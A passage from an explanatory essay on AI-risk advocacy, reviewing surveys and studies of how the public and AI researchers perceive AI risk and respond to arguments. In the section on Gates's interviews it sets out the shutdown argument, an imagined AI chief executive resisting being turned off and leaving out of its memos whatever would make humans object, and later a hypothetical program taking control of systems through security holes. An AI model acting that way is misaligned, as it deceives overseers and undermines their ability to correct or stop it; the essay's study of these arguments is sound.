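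Dread better predicted what people wanted done. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), which used a larger set of 81 hazards, Slovic reported that the more laypeople dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, but a small group of professional risk assessors, whose ratings mostly followed the number of deaths each hazard caused per year, ranked it twentieth.

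An AI takeover would score highly on both factors, since it would be uncontrollable, fatal on a huge scale and unprecedented. The theory therefore predicts that people who take the possibility seriously will fear it greatly. It is less useful for predicting who those people will be, because it averages across people to explain why some hazards frighten them more than others.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied the same approach to AI, comparing 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each participant judged a random 15 of 71 short scenarios, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether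 a development was good overall. The public is therefore already more worried than the experts, but this doesn't show that learning about AI calms people down, because people who like a technology are more likely to make a career of it.

In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz surveyed 1,275 white and 214 non-white Americans about environmental health hazards. As in earlier studies, white women saw much more risk than white men did. But non-white men and women gave similar answers, and white men saw less risk than any other group. Most of that gap came from roughly 30% of the white men, who rated the risks extremely low. These men tended to be richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of experts and institutions.

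The difference between the sexes did not appear among non-white respondents, which counts against a biological explanation for women's greater fear of technology. Flynn and his colleagues thought power, status and trust explained the pattern better. People who run a technology or profit from it have more reason to think it is well managed. The non-white sample was small and combined very different groups, so the finding about white men is firmer than the one about everyone else.

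These studies show who was worried at one moment. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues tested how information affects people's views. More than 80% of their roughly 1,850 American participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to read only a short definition and others to also read a balanced account of possible risks and benefits. They separately measured each person's values, distinguishing "hierarchical individualists," who respect authority and dislike interference with markets, from "egalitarian communitarians," who care more about equality and collective responsibility.

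Without the extra information, the researchers estimated that about 61% of each group thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Among those who read the balanced account, 86% of the hierarchical individualists and 23% of the egalitarian communitarians thought so. The same account moved people with different values in opposite directions, and an average over the whole sample would have hidden most of this effect.

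Kahan's team also found that people who already knew about nanotechnology liked it more, mainly because people with pro-technology values were more likely to have read about it. Anyone comparing informed and uninformed people can therefore mistake a difference in values for an effect of knowledge. The experiment is only a partial guide to AI-risk advocacy, because an advocate usually presents one side and most people have already heard of AI. It still gives advocates a reason to check whether an argument that persuades one group puts another off.

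### Before and after a talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how audience members answered the same questions about AI before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came. Of these, 129 completed an anonymous survey beforehand, 113 completed one afterwards, and 89 could be matched across both.

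Respondents to both surveys estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also rated their confidence in their answer, said whether they agreed with the sentence in the *Statement on AI Risk*, and gave their occupation or role. In the second survey, they also said how much they had heard of such arguments before that day.

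The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, taking the midpoint of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, since most people did not change their answer at all. Twenty-nine raised their estimate and six lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority went from 73% to 85%, and average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The changes in estimated risk depended heavily on what people had heard before:

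| Heard of the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The table omits the one attendee who had heard nothing at all, whose estimate rose. The groups arrived with similar estimates, so having less room to rise does not explain why the familiar attendees' estimates held steady. The talk created the gap, and by the end people who knew less gave higher probabilities than people who knew more.

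The groups are small, however. The 60% represents nine people, and two experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. Even the fact that no expert raised their estimate is weak evidence. If a quarter of all such experts would have raised theirs, a group of ten would still include none who did about one time in eighteen. The experts were also self-described and may not have done research on AI.

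The newcomers were also unusual, because they had chosen to spend an evening at a talk on a book with a very blunt title. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed with the *Statement on AI Risk*, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The result therefore suggests that people who are curious and somewhat worried will become more worried, but it provides very little evidence about people who would never have gone.

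Some of the movement may also have been politeness. Attendees answered the second survey just after an hour with Soares, and they almost certainly knew which answer he hoped for. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. The pressure could also produce part of the pattern in the table, because people with settled opinions are less likely to change their answers to please a speaker. Since the survey asked about prior familiarity only at the end, some attendees may have decided they had known "a little" because the talk had surprised them.

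Soares co-wrote the study and was also its speaker, and Kestin, the other author, was the moderator. They list most of these problems themselves, and simple counts leave little room for manipulation, so their role matters more for the interpretation. People who changed their estimates also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but a skilful speaker with a bad argument could have the same effect.

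Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later to see whether the change lasted. If hearing the arguments raised people's estimates permanently, those who had already heard a lot should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, but in the first survey their estimates were no higher. The effect may fade, further reading may supply counterarguments, or the newcomers who choose such an event may be unusually anxious to begin with. Any of these would make a ten-point rise on the night less valuable than it looks.

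### Twenty segments and five target groups

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to make the public care about responsible AI, wanted to find people who would act. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It then divided them into audience segments, as climate campaigners had done before it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe the procedure, which ran as follows:

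1. Respondents saw fifteen pairs of opposed statements, which the researchers had written to divide opinion, and placed themselves on a sliding scale between the two.
2. The researchers put all fifteen scales on the same footing. They subtracted the average answer from each person's answer and divided by the standard deviation, z = (x − μ) ÷ σ, so that a question did not count for more just because people's answers to it were more spread out. They also weighted the sample to represent each country's population and gave the five countries equal importance.
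3. They combined related questions using principal component analysis, which turns correlated answers into a smaller number of uncorrelated scores. Otherwise five questions about civic life would have had five times the influence of one about jobs. The first three scores captured 49% of the variation in the answers.
4. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The probability of finding a person with scores x is p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, S₁) + … + πₖN(x; μₖ, Sₖ), where each π is a cloud's share of the population, each μ its centre and each S its size and shape. An algorithm adjusted these quantities to make the actual answers as probable as possible, and each person then joined the cloud they most probably belonged to.
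5. They chose the number of clouds with the Bayesian information criterion, −2 log L + m log n. L measures how well the model fits, m is the number of quantities it has to estimate and n is the number of respondents. Lower is better, so an extra cloud has to improve the fit enough to pay for its added complexity. The criterion pointed to twenty.
6. From the twenty segments they picked five whose members worried more about some aspect of AI, or thought their jobs more exposed to it, and were also more inclined to take civic action.

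Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the results, names the five groups as Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. The later paper focuses on the first two and renames the Globalist Guardians "World Guardians".

The Tech-Positive Urbanites number about 20.2 million across the five countries. They are well educated, follow international news and protest much more often than the average citizen. Most have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones. They are keen users of AI and are more willing than most people to trust it with their finances or mentoring their children. But they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. In focus groups, some attributed this to who owns the technology. One, from Illinois, complained that rich people and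 "tech bros" saw only dollar signs.

The World Guardians, about 31.2 million people, worry more about society than about themselves. They are fairly affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They get much of their news from television, vote reliably and sign petitions. They feel their own jobs are fairly safe but are almost twice as likely as others to fear AI will make life harder for future generations. Among them, 57% worry about AI making decisions in war and 54% about it making decisions in politics. Another 60% think there is too little regulation, the highest share of any segment.

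Trippenbach and colleagues call such segments the easiest to mobilise, but their selection supports a narrower claim. They chose people who said they were worried and who already took part in civic life, which are sensible criteria for finding possible campaigners. But nobody in the survey heard an argument for AI risk, so it doesn't show who would be persuaded by one. This may hardly matter for the World Guardians, since many of them already want regulation and an advocate mainly has to make the issue more important to them. The Urbanites are a harder case, because their worry about jobs is far removed from a fear for the survival of the species.

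The boundaries between segments are also less natural than the names suggest. The model has twenty segments because that number gave the best trade-off between fit and complexity, and a model like this may split one lopsided group into several segments. With about 10,000 respondents, an average segment contains 500 people, or roughly 100 per country, which is a small sample for describing its members' television habits and voting records in detail.

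### A contest between messages

In October 2025 the same team tested which messages might move Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of the 1,063 people in an online sample answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person therefore saw each message three or four times, usually alongside different ones.

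Messages about jobs did best on average. Children came next, and the three messages about children had the most consistent scores of any theme. Weapons did moderately well, and inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Respondents over 65 reacted most strongly to children and jobs, and those aged 25 to 34 reacted most strongly to inequality. The messages about weapons appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

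Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for the public. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger outside their own experience, but they acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The Harvard audience, at least, did not recoil from a very blunt message about death, though people put off by such messages probably did not attend.

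The larger difficulty is that choosing between messages does not measure persuasion. In the usual model of such choices, each message has a strength u, and the chance that someone picks message i as the most compelling of four is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) ÷ [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + exp(u₃) + exp(u₄)].

Adding the same amount to every u multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so P doesn't change. The choices therefore show how the messages rank and how far apart they are, but not how strong any of them is. The 18 messages could rank the same way whether none of them moved anyone or all of them led people to call their representative.

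People may also pick a message because they already agree with it. Someone who has worried about redundancy for a year will find a message about jobs compelling and learn nothing from it. The same person may find extinction far-fetched at first and yet think about it for days. To measure how much a message changes people's views, the test would have had to show it to one random group and no message to another, then ask both the same questions. Instead, it recorded what people expected would move them, which is a poor substitute for what they later did. Seismic's own focus groups give reason for caution, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

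Leicht's worry about popular demands that make poor policy applies here too. The hope expressed in the paper is that anger over jobs or children will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. The paper includes the caveat that the anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots. The test is still useful to an advocate who has one slot in a mass campaign and wants people to stop and read, but it is much weaker evidence against explaining extinction risk to someone who has an hour to listen.

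### Who worries in 2026

Seismic did its fieldwork in 2025, and worry about AI is now very common in the United States. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast and only 8% think it too slow. About eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. When almost everyone is somewhat concerned, groups differ mainly in how many people are very concerned. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, gives these figures:

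| Group | Very concerned about AI | Very or somewhat excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 31% |
| Men | 32% | 40% |
| Democrats | 49% | 31% |
| Independents | 42% | 34% |
| Republicans | 28% | 38% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 40% | 29% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 31% | 52% |
| Say they know a great deal about AI | 50% | 44% |
| Say they know hardly anything about AI | 31% | 12% |

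The most familiar difference is between men and women. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 51% of women and 45% of men rated AI very or extremely risky for society. In Sweden, the think tank Futurion (2026) also found women more pessimistic. The Seismic Foundation announced a much larger gap, with women 2.2 times more concerned than men. A pollster would have to compare men and women within each racial group to learn whether Flynn's explanation applies to AI.

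Income makes less difference to concern about AI than one might expect. Seismic found that poorer respondents in the five countries it surveyed were substantially more concerned about AI's harms. In the Quinnipiac University poll, however, the share who were very concerned was 39% or 40% in every income band up to $200,000 and lower only above that. Excitement varied more with income, rising steadily from the poorest households to the richest.

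Age makes almost no difference to general concern about AI, with between 31% and 39% of every generation very concerned. Young people stand out on particular subjects. Among Generation Z, 81% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 57% of those born before 1946, and Generation Z was far more opposed to the military using AI to select targets. However, Eom and colleagues found a decline with age when they asked about risk to society, from 57% of those aged 18 to 25 to 44% of those over 65. Advocates who call young people "more worried about AI" should be able to say which worry they mean.

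Partisan differences also depend on the question. Eom and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found almost no gap, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rating AI very or extremely risky for society. But the gap in Quinnipiac's March poll was 21 points. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of both parties, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. Wording probably explains part of this variation, since someone can think AI risky for society without worrying much about it. Opinion may also have become more divided over the year.

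Most of these questions concern AI in general, and people worried about AI may be thinking of their electricity bills. A second poll with the same title, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked specifically about survival, and 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it. However, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. The poll came three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when the public may have been unusually anxious.

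Most voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct do not treat it as a top issue. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in late May and early June, in which 27% thought extinction from AI was likely but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% both thought it likely and ranked AI that highly, so most of the voters who ranked AI highly must have had some other reason. The result depends partly on how few issues voters could choose. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that in a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years.

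### Who changes

The people who worry most about AI are not always the most likely to change their minds. In the Quinnipiac University poll, Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned. At Harvard, the attendees who had heard most about AI risk were the least likely to raise their estimates. Knowing about AI is different from having heard about its risks, because someone may know AI well from using it at work without having heard the argument about extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that heavy users of AI were less likely than people who did not use it at all to think regulation was too light (63% against 71%). Still, advocates might start with well-informed people when they need volunteers, and might change more minds among people who have never heard the case.

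In a pilot study by Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 Americans, 20 of them Wilson's friends and relatives, each read one of four short texts about AI risk. The average participant spent three minutes on the whole exercise, and 79% said the text had made them more concerned. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, though the differences between the four texts could be due to chance. The 79% is better treated as an upper bound than as an estimate of how many people the texts persuaded, because Wilson asked people whether the text had changed them instead of measuring their concern before and after, and included no group that read something else. The answer options were also unbalanced, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one "less concerned", and people tend to give obliging answers when someone has just paid them or pleaded with them to read something.

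The best evidence of how opinions change outside a study comes from asking the same question years apart. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Only liberals became more concerned, though both groups had lived through the same three years of news. An advocate with only the 2023 results would have had no reason to prefer either group, and the 2026 results alone would suggest that liberals had always been more worried.

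The pattern resembles Kahan's nanotechnology result, but other explanations are possible. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears losing ground to China, and conservatives may be following his lead more than their own values. Liberals may have come to distrust technology companies for reasons unrelated to extinction. The pollster did not follow the same individuals, so some worried people may have started calling themselves liberal. Whatever the explanation, liberals may not be easier to persuade than conservatives from now on, because many of the persuadable ones may already have changed their minds.

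People's attitudes to AI may be a better guide to who is persuadable than their age, sex or party. *The UK AI Compass*, a survey of 2,911 British adults with five focus groups, divides the public into six mindsets about AI and finds that these predict how people respond to messages more reliably than demographic categories do. If the same is true elsewhere, an advocate would learn more by asking someone two or three questions about AI than by noting their age and sex.

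## Can AI researchers be persuaded that their work is dangerous?

Advocates who disagree about whether machine-learning researchers can still be persuaded have mostly relied on their own impressions. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have publicly changed their minds, but two famous scientists are a poor guide to the many thousands of less prominent researchers. Better evidence comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, who in 2022 talked to 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI and asked most of them months later whether the conversation had made any difference.

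### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates held the interviews in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, the website that holds the transcripts, 92 of the researchers came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The other five were recommended. The researchers were mostly early in their careers, with a median age of about 30. Thirty-eight were PhD students and three were full professors.

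Gates emailed people selected at random, but usually fewer than 5% agreed to talk, so the interviewees were not a random sample. Gates thinks those who agreed tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time, liked discussing their work or wanted the money. The emails described a study of how researchers see AI and did not mention AI safety, so unlike the Harvard audience, the interviewees had not chosen to hear about extinction. But people willing to talk to a stranger for an hour may also be more willing than most to consider an unusual idea.

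Gates first asked each researcher whether AI would ever become general enough to do every job people now do, including a scientist's or a chief executive's, and if so when. Gates then presented two arguments, using an imaginary AI chief executive as the example.

The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, someone might tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Programmers find it hard to turn wishes like these into mathematical goals, so the system may pursue something slightly different.

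The shutdown argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from turning them off, even without a survival instinct. The AI chief executive predicts that its plans will fail if someone shuts it down. If a human has to approve its one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would make the human object.

Of the 95 researchers who gave a view on the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 called that one valid. These counts are generous, because Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the interviews together, included anyone who called an argument valid even once. At least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid within the same hour. Some were presumably thinking aloud. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the labelling, because one person did most of it without a systematic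 check.

Researchers who rejected the alignment argument mostly expected ordinary engineering to deal with the problem. Some thought the field would solve it in the normal course of developing AI, or that companies would test their systems and fix faults before release. Others thought designers would not choose a goal that caused such trouble, or that alignment did not have to be perfect. Several pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Similarly, the main replies to the shutdown argument were that designers would avoid creating an incentive to resist shutdown, and that people or other AI systems would monitor the AI. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were worse.

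Most of these objections accept that a badly specified goal could do harm but assume that someone will prevent it. Gates and Shermohammed similarly found that many researchers did not work on the problem themselves because they thought governments, leading AI companies or society in general had it under control. An advocate can answer that belief with facts about how few people work on safety, without having to win an argument about superintelligence.

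### What the researchers said months later

In late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to do something new at work, both high figures for one conversation with a stranger.

But Gates had no control group of similar researchers who did not have the conversation. Five months of news about language models, among other things, might have changed some of the 42 researchers' minds anyway. The follow-up question required them to separate the effect of the interview from everything else, which is hard to do. A firmer test would have been to discuss something neutral, such as working habits, with a random half of them and compare the two halves in July. The effect would probably have been smaller than 51%, though nobody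 knows by how much.

The question also didn't specify the direction of the effect. Among researchers who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Perhaps the conversation changed the sceptics most, or perhaps some of them left with better reasons to disagree. "Something new at work" is just as vague, since it could mean reading a paper or starting a new line of research.

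Some of the other results look better than they should because Gates put certain questions mainly to receptive people. Gates tended not to ask researchers about working on alignment if they had dismissed general AI or rejected the arguments, because the question would only have frustrated them. Of the 55 who answered, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. If nobody else would have been interested, the true share is 13 of 97, or 13%. Similarly, 24 of 58 people (41%) said they had changed their mind about something during the interview, but Gates usually skipped that question with people who seemed unlikely to have done so. Those 24 are only 25% of all 97. The July email does not have this problem because it went to almost everyone.

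Of the 13 researchers who expressed interest in working on alignment, 11 answered the follow-up, and none of them reported doing anything new. All 12 people who did report a new action had either said they would not work on alignment or never answered the question. This could be luck. If each of the 11 had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, there would be about a one in six chance that none of them acted. But the result gives advocates no reason to treat expressed interest as a sign of what a researcher will do.

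### Liking an argument and believing it

Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, also ran a pilot study in 2022 to find out which introductions to AI safety appealed most to researchers. They asked 28 people who had published at major machine-learning conferences to rate several essays and a talk from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

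A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt came first on the combined score. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by the AI researcher Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell. An essay by the AI-risk analyst Ajeya Cotra did poorly, and Joe Carlsmith's philosophical case for existential risk came last. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and for material from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

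Steinhardt's success fits his 2014 advice to MIRI to start from what researchers already believe. One reader objected that his posts explain little about AI risk. They mainly argue that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, which few researchers would dispute. The reader pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won by these measures. Another reader guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real research field and why some people expect a catastrophe.

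Another reader defended the gentler approach, arguing that if an uncontroversial article gets researchers thinking about how AI might change, they might be more open to an argument about extinction several months later, or even work it out for themselves. Someone else was worried by this and thought advocates should choose arguments because they are true, not because they are well received. The defender answered that drawing people's attention to a topic leaves them freer to disagree than pushing them towards a conclusion does.

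The reply is plausible, but the study cannot support it, because nobody checked what the 28 participants believed before or afterwards. Testing it would require giving one group Steinhardt's posts and then Carlsmith's essay, giving another group only the essay, and comparing how much each group's estimate of the risk changed.

Who wrote each piece may also have mattered as much as what it said. Researchers may find an idea insightful coming from a respected colleague and speculative coming from a stranger, so one reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates's talk is a partial exception, since it did well even though Gates was not an AI researcher. But the participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, although Gates reports that they seemed quite happy to criticise.

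### Four short readings

A later experiment did measure beliefs before and after reading. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics who had published at NeurIPS. About 9% were AI safety researchers. The survey first asked how well the experts knew several concepts from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and protect itself.

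About 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. More of them, 47%, knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Field's summary states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which understates the experts' knowledge.

Experts who were less familiar with AI safety ideas were also less worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Safety researchers could account for much of that correlation, since they knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than everyone else. Some of it may also arise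 because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

Each expert then read one of four short texts, assigned at random:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on why alignment is hard
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the dangers of powerful technologies in general
- part of *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of AI in the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
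- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither general AI nor extinction and served as the comparison

The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading the texts. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Field sees the small changes as a sign that experts firmly hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't.

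The experiment was too small to establish that. Only 87 people finished the reading stage, or about 22 for each text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that size gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result only if the true difference is at least about (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.84 standard deviations. On Field's five-point scale that is a whole point, for example from "neutral" to "agree". Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes the test more sensitive, but it could still easily miss a modest effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, whereas Gates talked to people for most of an hour and could answer their objections.

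The experts in Field's survey already agreed with part of the warning. About 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% thought that catastrophic risks were overstated. Someone can hold both views if they think the risks deserve attention, but less than they get. An advocate who tells such a person that the risks matter is repeating something they already believe.

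### What researchers worry about

The largest recent survey suggests that few AI researchers worry most about existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 researchers who had recently posted papers on AI. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

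Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* points out that researchers outside the 3% named closely related worries. Another 4% wrote about alignment and control, 2% about superintelligent or sentient AI and 1% about humans losing power. With the 3%, these come to about 10%, or slightly less if some answers fell under more than one heading.

An earlier survey seems to contradict this. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On the version of the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted for their Harvard audience, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average to 16.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise this survey for treating researchers as forecasters and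 hiding how uncertain they are.

The two results are compatible, however, because the 2023 survey measured belief and the 2024 survey measured salience. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and regards a flood of misinformation as certain may well name misinformation rather than extinction. Similarly, many more voters think extinction likely than rank AI among their top issues. With a large minority of researchers, then, advocates may need to explain why a 5% or 10% chance of extinction should take priority, more than to establish that the risk exists.

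Nearly a quarter of the free-text answers were about what other people do with AI after it leaves the laboratory. O'Donovan and colleagues observe that these answers treat the technology and its creators as neutral and its users as the problem. Two-thirds of the researchers did agree that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the world, but they accept this principle more readily than they apply it to their own field.

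A group that has studied AI risks more closely is much more alarmed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see one another's answers and can revise their own over several rounds. For each of 24 kinds of risk, experts in that area estimated the probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments added no further safeguards. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24, including 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and about 17% for misaligned AI.

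A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, so the figures are not estimates of extinction. Each expert also rated only risks within their own expertise, and these experts probably take those risks more seriously than a typical machine-learning researcher would.

Still, the Delphi results answer two objections from Gates's interviews. The experts rated the developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for almost every risk, so those developers have little reason to assume that others are handling it. The experts also expected practical, affordable safeguards to reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI from about 17% to 9%. Like many of Gates's sceptics, Saeri and colleagues' panel believes ordinary engineering and regulation would help a great deal, but it does not assume that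 anyone will put them in place.

Opinion may have moved further in the past year. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher could hold this view because of concerns about jobs or misuse, not only extinction, and the survey does not show what changed anyone's mind.

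### How progress has changed the objections

Among Gates's interviewees in 2022, 22% thought that general AI would never exist, usually because they could not see how current progress would lead to it. This view was often not firmly held. Of the thirty people who said at some point that general AI would never happen, nine went on to estimate when it would.

By 2024, researchers more often doubted that general AI was near or that existing methods would lead to it. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that general AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of the researchers they questioned thought general AI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, though those who disagreed may still have thought it likely.

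The argument that nothing in current systems points towards general AI has become much weaker since then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours the task would take a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts this length at 1.5 hours for April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and thought there was an even chance of it reaching eight hours by 2030. By December, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" is a looser standard than 80%.

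AI progress has also made some narrower objections outdated. One of Gates's interviewees doubted that GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, could carry out a harmful plan, because it kept switching between personalities. A reader of the transcript replied that companies would make their systems more coherent anyway, since incoherence made them less useful. That reply has held up well, because a model cannot complete a day's work without sticking to a plan.

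Faith in testing and oversight has survived better, since progress in AI does not by itself show that engineers will fail to keep up. Researchers who come to expect general AI also do not necessarily become afraid of it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who considered general AI inevitable were more likely to worry about extinction or alignment, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

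### A demand for experiments

The self-described AI researcher who told advocates in the late 2010s to stop producing "more verbiage" also explained what would count as evidence. This person thought the arguments relied on an idealised machine that optimises a single goal with unlimited computing power, and that nobody was building anything like it. They argued that new engineering fails at the first attempt, and that an AI that went wrong would get stuck until a human debugged it. They compared designing safeguards in advance to designing safety equipment for giant hot-air balloons in the seventeenth century, although the aircraft that eventually carried passengers had fixed wings.

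The sceptic proposed that developers build real prototypes, put them in simulated environments with traps that invite dangerous behaviour, and see whether the prototypes behave dangerously. If they did, that would be the time to think about safeguards. The sceptic wanted "repeatable experimental results" from advocates.

This was a reasonable request, and the researchers in Gates and Burns's reading study made a similar one. Someone in the discussion replied with a hypothetical case in which a program learns to reason about computer code, finds security holes in important systems and takes control of them. This person admitted that no such program existed and thought creating one would be a major advance.

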